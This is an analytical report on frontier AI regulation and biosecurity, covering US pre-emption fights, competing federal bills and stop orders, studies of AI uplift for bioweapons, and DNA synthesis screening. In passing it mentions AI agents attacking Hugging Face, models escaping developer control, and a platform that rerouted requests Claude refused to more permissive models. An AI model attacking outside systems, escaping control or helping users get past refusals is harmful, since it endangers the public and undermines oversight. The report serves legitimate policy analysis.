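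The EU has taken a partial step towards a public standard. Companies still set their own limits under the Code, but the Commission can find their measures inadequate. The effect of this power depends on whether the Commission has the staff and the willingness to overrule a developer on a technical question. Legislators would have to go further to make every model meet a common standard before release, as licensing proposals would.

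### The dispute over federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called pre-emption. Technology companies have long wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information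 Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission can cancel a state law.

The administration has had more success with political pressure. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill, which was much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

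The main bill in Congress is a bipartisan one from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the preemption. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

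On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of this. Under its "floor pre-emption", the federal law would override state laws only if they protect people less. As of 29 November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The effect will depend largely on who decides which law is more protective. A federal deadline of 72 hours would probably replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state audit is harder to compare with a federal one that uses a different method.

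Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that companies need one set of rules across all 50 states and that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure covers all state AI laws, not just those on frontier models, and depends on the association's own assumptions. The argument is weak against frontier laws, because the three statutes are nearly identical and their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

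Fiefia opposes a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which would include an epidemic. So even a defender of state power can accept a strong enough national law on these dangers. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts.

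*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass their own laws before Congress acts.

The state laws leave room for a federal system. California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. An administration that wanted one national system could partly achieve it by making federal requirements as strict as the states'.

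### Britain and China

Britain has no statute for frontier models. Existing regulators apply general law in their own fields, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. China has binding rules, but they centre on services offered to the public. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Officials pay most attention to what the chatbot tells its users. The rules don't cover research models that a company never offers to the public.

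## Proposals for licences, independent evaluators and stop orders

American states can fine a frontier developer that breaks its own safety plan, but they have no specific power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Proposals for stronger oversight draw on four powers: requiring permission before a company trains or releases a model, having an independent body assess its precautions, ordering it to stop, and making it pay through the courts for harm afterwards. Most bills combine two or more of these powers, and Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

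### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, a company must convince an official that its model is safe enough before the model can go on the market. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed such a system in September 2025 in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), developers would submit their advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, and the department could demand the code, training data and weights. A developer that failed to get approval could presumably go to court, as companies can over most federal decisions, but its model would stay off the market during the case.

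A company that released a model without complying would pay $1 million a day. The largest companies might choose to pay, since $365 million a year is less than 2% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries instead that the bill would be too restrictive, and calls it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

OpenAI has moved some way towards supporting prior approval of models. On 9 September 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Whether these gates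 amount to a licence depends on who decides whether a model passes.

OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful models. Critics close to the White House reply that the big developers are lobbying for rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. That objection is weaker against rules that exempt smaller rivals, though a start-up would face the full cost of complying once it caught up.

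To slow runaway self-improvement, a government would have to license training or internal use as well as release. Officials would have to decide whether to license a training run before anyone knew what the model could do.

### Comparisons with aircraft, drugs and banks

Supporters of licensing often cite aircraft certification as a precedent. Before a new airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration checks its design against published standards. One standard requires any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but nobody can calculate such a rate for an AI model.

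Certifying a new type of aircraft often takes five years or more, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute got different results from two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks. But aviation officials review significant changes to an approved design without starting over, and an AI regulator could do the same if it knew which changes mattered.

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in Congress, a company has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Drug regulators apply the same test to medicines, but they can use trials that measure side effects in thousands of patients. Nobody can run a trial of epidemics, so an evaluator would have to compare benefits that are fairly easy to see, such as faster research, with a guess at the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

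Bank supervision is a better model for a product that changes monthly, because examiners supervise the whole institution. At the largest banks, they work all year, read confidential records and can demand changes at any time. Similar supervision of an AI developer could cover its internal use of models as well as its products. However, bank examiners can use agreed measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its loans, and they can still act too slowly. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make it fix them in time.

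### Who assesses the developer, and who pays

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to bank supervision. It would require every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years to hire an "independent verification organization". These evaluators would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would check their methods and their independence from the industry.

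Evaluators would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, while the auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a company follows its own plan. The evaluators would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. The company would then have 14 days to tell the evaluator how it planned to fix any problems. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act.

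Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, has looser rules for evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

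Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that evaluators paid by the companies have a conflict of interest. Banning fees that depend on the result removes only part of that conflict, because a company that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time. Sellers of mortgage securities similarly shopped for lenient credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

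In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who read the draft. Bullock calls licensing "the bare minimum" and expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But he thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors better access to information and specifying that their work is ongoing.

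Anthropic had itself suggested stronger safeguards in its Advanced AI Framework (2026), under which a common industry fund could pay evaluators and an agency could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random. Drug companies already pay fees towards the cost of official reviews without choosing the reviewer. Random assignment would make it hard for a company to seek out a lenient evaluator, although few organisations are yet qualified to carry out the evaluations.

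The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, which would avoid company money. It models the plan on FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, but its version would be more independent of the industry, because in FedRAMP the cloud company usually hires the assessor. The plan is narrower than either bill, because it would only improve the voluntary tests of hacking ability under Trump's June order.

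### Two ways to order a stop

The two bills differ most over who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary issue a stop order, which the company can challenge afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington first.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
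| Scale of risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control |
| Evidence needed at first | Secretary's preliminary finding | Case that satisfies the judge |
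| Court's role | Reviews the final order | Decides before anything stops |
| What it can halt | Development, release or internal use | The same |
| Other federal agencies | May not act on the same ground | May not suspend a model |

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but can skip this step if the danger is too close to wait. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself holds and decides within 30 days. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed if the danger persists.

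Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the order was justified. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic's draft protects companies better against a mistaken or spiteful order. But the model stays in use while the department prepares its case and the judge considers it, and that could take too long if agents were already attacking outside systems.

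Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (5 November 2026) describes Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senate majority leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another.

### Objections to Anthropic's draft

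Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could not block a model that might kill only a few people, and harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. The threshold of 50 people matters less for bioterrorism, since an epidemic could easily exceed it.

The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. A model that can help a beginner grow a pathogen creates a lasting risk, but the department could rarely prove that somebody was about to use it that way. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by defining an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending".

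Anthropic's trigger for blocking a model is also poorly suited to runaway self-improvement. The company's June framework listed automated research and development as a fourth category of catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the draft does not include it as a ground for blocking a model. To block a model over self-improvement, the department would have to argue that the model was about to evade its developer's control.

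Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi also quotes, objects to how much the department would have to prove. It would have to explain why nothing less than a suspension would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would give the department's view no special weight and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin reads the draft as also preventing states from suspending models, and thinks it would protect the public less than existing law does.

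*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June ideas in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He wrote that the thresholds came from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the company would revise the sections on state law and was still considering how to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

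The California precedent is weaker than it sounds, because California uses those figures to decide which risks a company must plan for and report. Anthropic would use them, along with a requirement that the danger be imminent, to decide when the government may intervene. A higher threshold for intervention could be reasonable, but California's figures do not show how high it should be.

Some of the criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which has the same casualty and damage figures and also bars other agencies, and even the president, from halting a model on this ground. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed. The government would learn about many incidents that it had no emergency power to act on.

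Bullock considers Anthropic's draft the weaker bill overall but sees a reason for its caution about emergency powers, which a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a real concern. An emergency order that lapsed within days unless a judge confirmed it would let the government act quickly while removing much of the risk of abuse, and Anthropic's June framework included a similar option.

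### Paying for harm afterwards

Under liability law, a judge or jury decides the case after the harm, using evidence of what the company did and what resulted, so no official has to predict what a model will do. The losing side can appeal, and the process often takes years.

The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, according to Reason. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that no new liability law is needed for the next few years. He writes that ordinary common law already applies to AI, which lacks the special legal shield that protects internet services. Anthropic's June framework would preserve common-law claims even against a company that had complied with every federal rule.

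The prospect of paying damages may make developers more careful about frequent harms that victims can trace to a product. It gives them less reason to guard against bioterrorism, because victims would have to show that the attacker used a particular model and that the model made a difference to the attack. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That should make them easier to recruit, but it removes one reason for them to be thorough.

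### Hosted models and published weights

Export controls made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI calls these controls "a de facto licensing regime" and argues that they show the need for a proper federal law.

The controls worked because Anthropic hosts its models, which means customers send requests to models running on computers the company controls. Anthropic could therefore cut everyone off at once and restore access later.

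The developer of an open-weight model can take down its download page, but copies on other people's computers keep working. A FRONTIER Act order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone who had independently downloaded the weights before the order could keep using them. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, but only those held by people it binds. American officials would have even less control over copies abroad.

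The last good opportunity to stop such a model therefore comes before publication. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the weights, but the developer would not have to wait for anyone's approval.

Supporters of reviewing open-weight models before release argue that a mistake would be permanent. Testers could examine the model without its safeguards, and even a delay of a few months would give hospitals and DNA suppliers time to prepare. A company can correct a mistake with a hosted model after release, which is a good reason to treat hosted and open-weight models differently.

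Opponents reply that an American review would not stop Chinese developers from publishing similar models. They add that it would deprive researchers and small companies of models they can inspect, adapt and run privately, and leave more power with the few companies that sell closed ones. OpenAI says national safety rules should not restrict open models. American law may also be an obstacle, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to weights.

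Prior review is most useful for the first open-weight model that would substantially help an attacker with a pathogen. Blocking a later model of similar ability would achieve little, because the attacker could use the earlier one. A narrow rule could therefore require review only when a model's biological capabilities clearly exceed those of models already in circulation, if testers can measure the difference.

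## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

AI helps novices a great deal with written biology problems, but nobody has shown that it helps them nearly as much in a laboratory. Most of the public evidence comes from two studies published in February 2026, one of people solving problems at a computer and the other of people working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### The stages of an attack

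In broad terms, an attacker has to plan the attack, obtain a pathogen or the material to make one, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen and release it. Researchers have mostly measured AI's help with planning and laboratory work. Planning is cheap to study because it takes place on paper. Laboratory work costs more to study, but volunteers can practise similar skills on harmless organisms. None of the studies described here measured whether AI helps anyone obtain restricted material, produce a pathogen in quantity or release it. A realistic test of those stages would be dangerous and in many cases illegal.

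An attacker has to get through every stage, so help with only one has a limited effect. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of passing each of five stages, and so about a 3% chance of passing all five. If AI raised its chance at one stage to 70%, its overall chance would be a little over 4%. But if the group had almost no chance at some other stage, it would still be very unlikely to succeed.

### A trial with 153 novices

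Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

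Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff taught safety but no techniques, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

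The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%).

The AI group did better on several lesser measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit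 that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

### What four against five can show

So few participants finished that two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, six to five. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to above 2.6, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling them.

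The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had also predicted rates that were far too high. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

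The pooled estimate makes better use of the data because it counts successes at every task. It gives a probability of about 85% that AI helped at least a little. But the researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had committed to in advance. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a typical single task with mid-2025 models, so it isn't a ceiling on how much today's AI could help with a whole attack.

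Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply to a real attacker. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could carry out a complete project. But a determined attacker might put in more effort than the participants did. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

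Newer models might also give a different result, but no public trial of this kind appears to have used the models of 2026. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR considers the cost less of an obstacle than people assume, since leading written tests of biological skill have cost between about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It suggests that companies could pool funds for such trials or AI safety institutes could run them, though one trial would use almost a fifth of CAISSI's yearly $10 million. Even with the money, repeating the trial for each generation of models would be difficult, because companies would be selling better models by the time the results came out.

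### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

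Unlike the laboratory trial, this study leaves little doubt that AI had an effect, because even the bottom of the interval is well above one. The safeguards of the time may also have worked poorly. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, although the models were supposed to withhold some of it.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices must have failed to ask for good answers or to recognise them. They might therefore gain more from AI by learning to use it better, even if the models stopped improving.

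However, participants handled no biological materials, so the study shows that a beginner can get a correct answer to a hard question, but not that they could use it in a lab. Scale AI, the company where much of the research team worked, acknowledges that a person would still have to turn the knowledge into action.

### Where the help gets lost

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

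SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the research organisation RAND read the transcripts of the trial and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of their analysis, this suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues saw the problem mainly in the DNA task, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A novice could lose days to a mistake that an expert might notice at once. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

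How much each explanation contributed matters for policy. A text-based model cannot easily teach manual skill, so the lack of that skill could remain a barrier for years. But developers are already working to make models' advice more accurate for legitimate scientists, so if wrong advice was the main reason that AI didn't help more people finish, the trial's reassuring result could already be out of date.

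Britain's AI Security Institute has also found a gap between AI models' knowledge and their practical ability. Specialists scored 38% on its biology questions, and the best models have since scored far higher. But the institute warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to support laboratory work as well as a trained researcher does. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute reported in December 2025 that models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

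The institute's other results from that month are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. That is close to the fourfold gain on computer tasks, and it too mainly concerns what people can write down. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. This shows that such success is possible, but not how many of those novices would have succeeded without AI.

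### Rebuilding restricted tools

Some developers of biological AI models publish only part of what is needed to build them, either to protect the models' commercial value or to keep them from people who might misuse them. The AI Security Institute's main public finding on biology in the autumn of 2026 comes from *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, published on 26 October, which examines whether a general-purpose AI agent could rebuild such a model from the limited public information.

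The institute and SecureBio gave this task to coding agents running on both closed and open-weight models. The agents worked in a sealed computing environment with specialised chips but no internet access, and had to write the software and train the biological model themselves. The full study, *ReproBAIT* (2026), found that the agents could reproduce selected functions of these biological models well, but none clearly reproduced the most complex ones.

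Withholding code therefore seems to protect complex biological models better than simple ones, and the protection may weaken as coding agents improve. Some evidence suggests that the agents remembered published models from their training. If so, they might do worse on a secret model. The researchers could not determine how much memory contributed. Their study also did not test whether a rebuilt model would help anyone make a weapon. Someone with a rebuilt model would still need to understand its output and do the laboratory work.

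### Viruses designed by AI

In August 2026 the journal *Science* published the first complete, working virus genomes designed by AI. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used models that learn from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team based the designs on ΦX174, a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. When they built and tested the designs, 16 produced working viruses.

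The 16 phages were more than minor variations on the original. One packages its DNA using a protein only distantly related to the one in ΦX174, and the 16 differed in how well they grew. Patrick Cai, a specialist in synthetic genomes at the University of Manchester, called the work "an important milestone" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, but noted that the genomes were relatively small.

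The study shows that AI can design a whole virus, not just improve part of one. However, these viruses infect bacteria and cannot make people ill. ΦX174 has only about 5,400 letters of genetic code, and scientists have studied it for decades. Designing a virus that spreads between people would require predicting how it behaves in a human body, which was not part of the study. The study also doesn't show whether AI helps novices, because specialists with a laboratory did the work. It is mainly relevant to the danger that a skilled group could use AI to make something new.

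### Where developers set their thresholds

Anthropic decides which precautions a model needs based on whether it can help people make known biological weapons or new ones. A model that can help with known weapons is above the lower threshold and needs strong safeguards against misuse. The higher threshold is for help that could lead to something worse than any existing pathogen, for which there might be no vaccine or treatment. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to help people make known weapons but not new ones.

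OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework draws a similar line but also considers who receives the help. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses the same threshold for known and new weapons, which a model reaches if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

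Because of these differences, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. A model that gave a trained microbiologist useful help with a known pathogen but was too unreliable for a beginner might concern Google more than OpenAI. The fixed comparison with 2021 matters more each year. Without it, a company could argue that its new model gives no uplift because last year's chatbots were nearly as good.

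Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training, Hindustan Times reports. The Active Site trial does not contradict those decisions. It failed to show that AI helps, but its interval extends above 2.6, so it also didn't provide the evidence the companies wanted that AI doesn't help much.

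The higher threshold is harder to test because no one can safely check whether a novel pathogen would work. Testers also need to consider what a general-purpose model can do with other software. A chatbot that could not design a virus itself might still operate a biological AI model that can, or rebuild parts of one, as the agents in *ReproBAIT* did.

### MI5's warning

On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that among the possible misuses of AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to change the threat from biological weapons. He called the danger "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He worried that AI could make relatively unskilled people more capable if companies' safeguards fail, and that it could generate new pathogens. He said many terrorists have wanted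 chemical, biological or radiological weapons since at least the September 11 attacks, but have found them hard to obtain.

McCallum described no plot in which anyone had used AI to work on a biological weapon. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI for other purposes, such as reconnaissance. According to University of Cambridge research reported by the Irish Times in September, militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots for tasks that included designing explosive devices. This is good evidence that terrorists will ask AI for help with weapons, though explosives are far easier to make than a pathogen.

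MI5 also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, which draws on the AI Security Institute, among others. McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities" (quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*). The centre could fill a gap in the research, because the institute can measure how much a model helps but is poorly placed to know who is seeking that help.

The suspicious users that Anthropic has described were scientists, not beginners. In September the company reported five cases from the previous nine months in which people used or tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning studies of bird flu. Classifiers blocked the researcher from using the company's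 stronger models, and Anthropic estimated that the weaker ones helped only to a limited extent. All of this comes from Anthropic, which did not claim that the users intended harm. The work could also have helped prepare for a natural outbreak.

Another of the five cases shows that one company's safeguards may achieve little on their own. A user reached Claude through an intermediary platform. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically passed it to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned under new identities.

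### The sceptics' case

Many biologists think AI removes the easier obstacles to making a biological weapon but not the harder ones. Hindustan Times quotes Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, as saying that making a dangerous agent is "not as simple" as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that a textbook alone cannot teach someone to find out why an experiment failed and fix the next one, but reports that AI models are helping with this.

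Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, is less worried about lone amateurs than about states and organisations that already have trained scientists and secure laboratories. In a Guardian analysis relayed by enikos.gr's *MI5*, she argues that AI strengthens their expertise without replacing it. The cases Anthropic reported fit her view better than the fear of a lone amateur. If she is right, blocking beginners' questions will do little about the most serious users, because their requests look much like those of any other virologist.

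The laboratory trial partly supports the sceptics, because about 94% of the novices did not complete the core tasks even with eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. It also suggests that experts can overestimate how hard practical work is. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI managed it.

The sceptics' argument about materials is stronger than their argument about skill, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Better models may teach people more and make fewer mistakes, but they cannot supply a pathogen or the DNA to make one. Unlike the participants in the trial, an attacker would have to obtain these materials, possibly from a supplier who can refuse the order.

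## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A supplier of made-to-order DNA may be able to stop an attacker whom every AI company has missed. Synthesis screening means checking orders for DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. It happens at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, so it works the same way whether the customer had help from a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI.

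Screening is the most developed government measure against AI-assisted bioterrorism, partly because it began long before the current worry about AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report that by the mid-2000s private groups were writing screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. Officials who wanted rules therefore started with working tools and a fairly cooperative industry, which nobody regulating frontier models has had. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) rank screening among the most mature biosecurity measures. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, but concede that technical change could one day make it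 less reliable than they had hoped.

### What happens to an order

Suppose a university researcher orders a gene 1,500 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long. The supplier's software first compares the gene with databases of known sequences to look for a "sequence of concern". Under the American framework of 2024, it had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). A stretch was of concern if its best match was to a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, unless an unregulated organism had exactly the same sequence. Related organisms share a lot of DNA, so without that exception the software would flag many harmless orders.

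The supplier also checks that the researcher exists, works at the university and has a plausible use for the gene. Buyers may pass the material on, so if an order contains a sequence of concern, US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying every recipient and keeping a record of each transfer.

A specialist then reviews anything the software has flagged, a step the industry has long insisted on. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, federal guidance from 2010 relied on the single best database match, whereas members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of suppliers, had a person review the full list of matches. A person can recognise, for example, that a flagged gene is one that vaccine developers often use.

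If the specialist is satisfied, the supplier ships the order. Otherwise the supplier asks the customer for more information, and if the specialist is still not satisfied, it refuses the order and reports it to the authorities. The supplier keeps a record either way. After an unexplained outbreak, investigators could use these records to find out who had bought related material.

### Why almost all flagged orders are innocent

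Very few people who order DNA want to hurt anyone, so even accurate software mostly flags honest customers. In a hypothetical example with simple numbers, suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people who intend harm. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the innocent ones.

The software therefore flags nine dangerous orders and about 10,000 innocent ones. Only about one flagged order in 1,100 is dangerous, even though the software correctly clears 99% of innocent orders. If there were one dangerous order a year instead of ten, about one flagged order in 11,000 would be dangerous.

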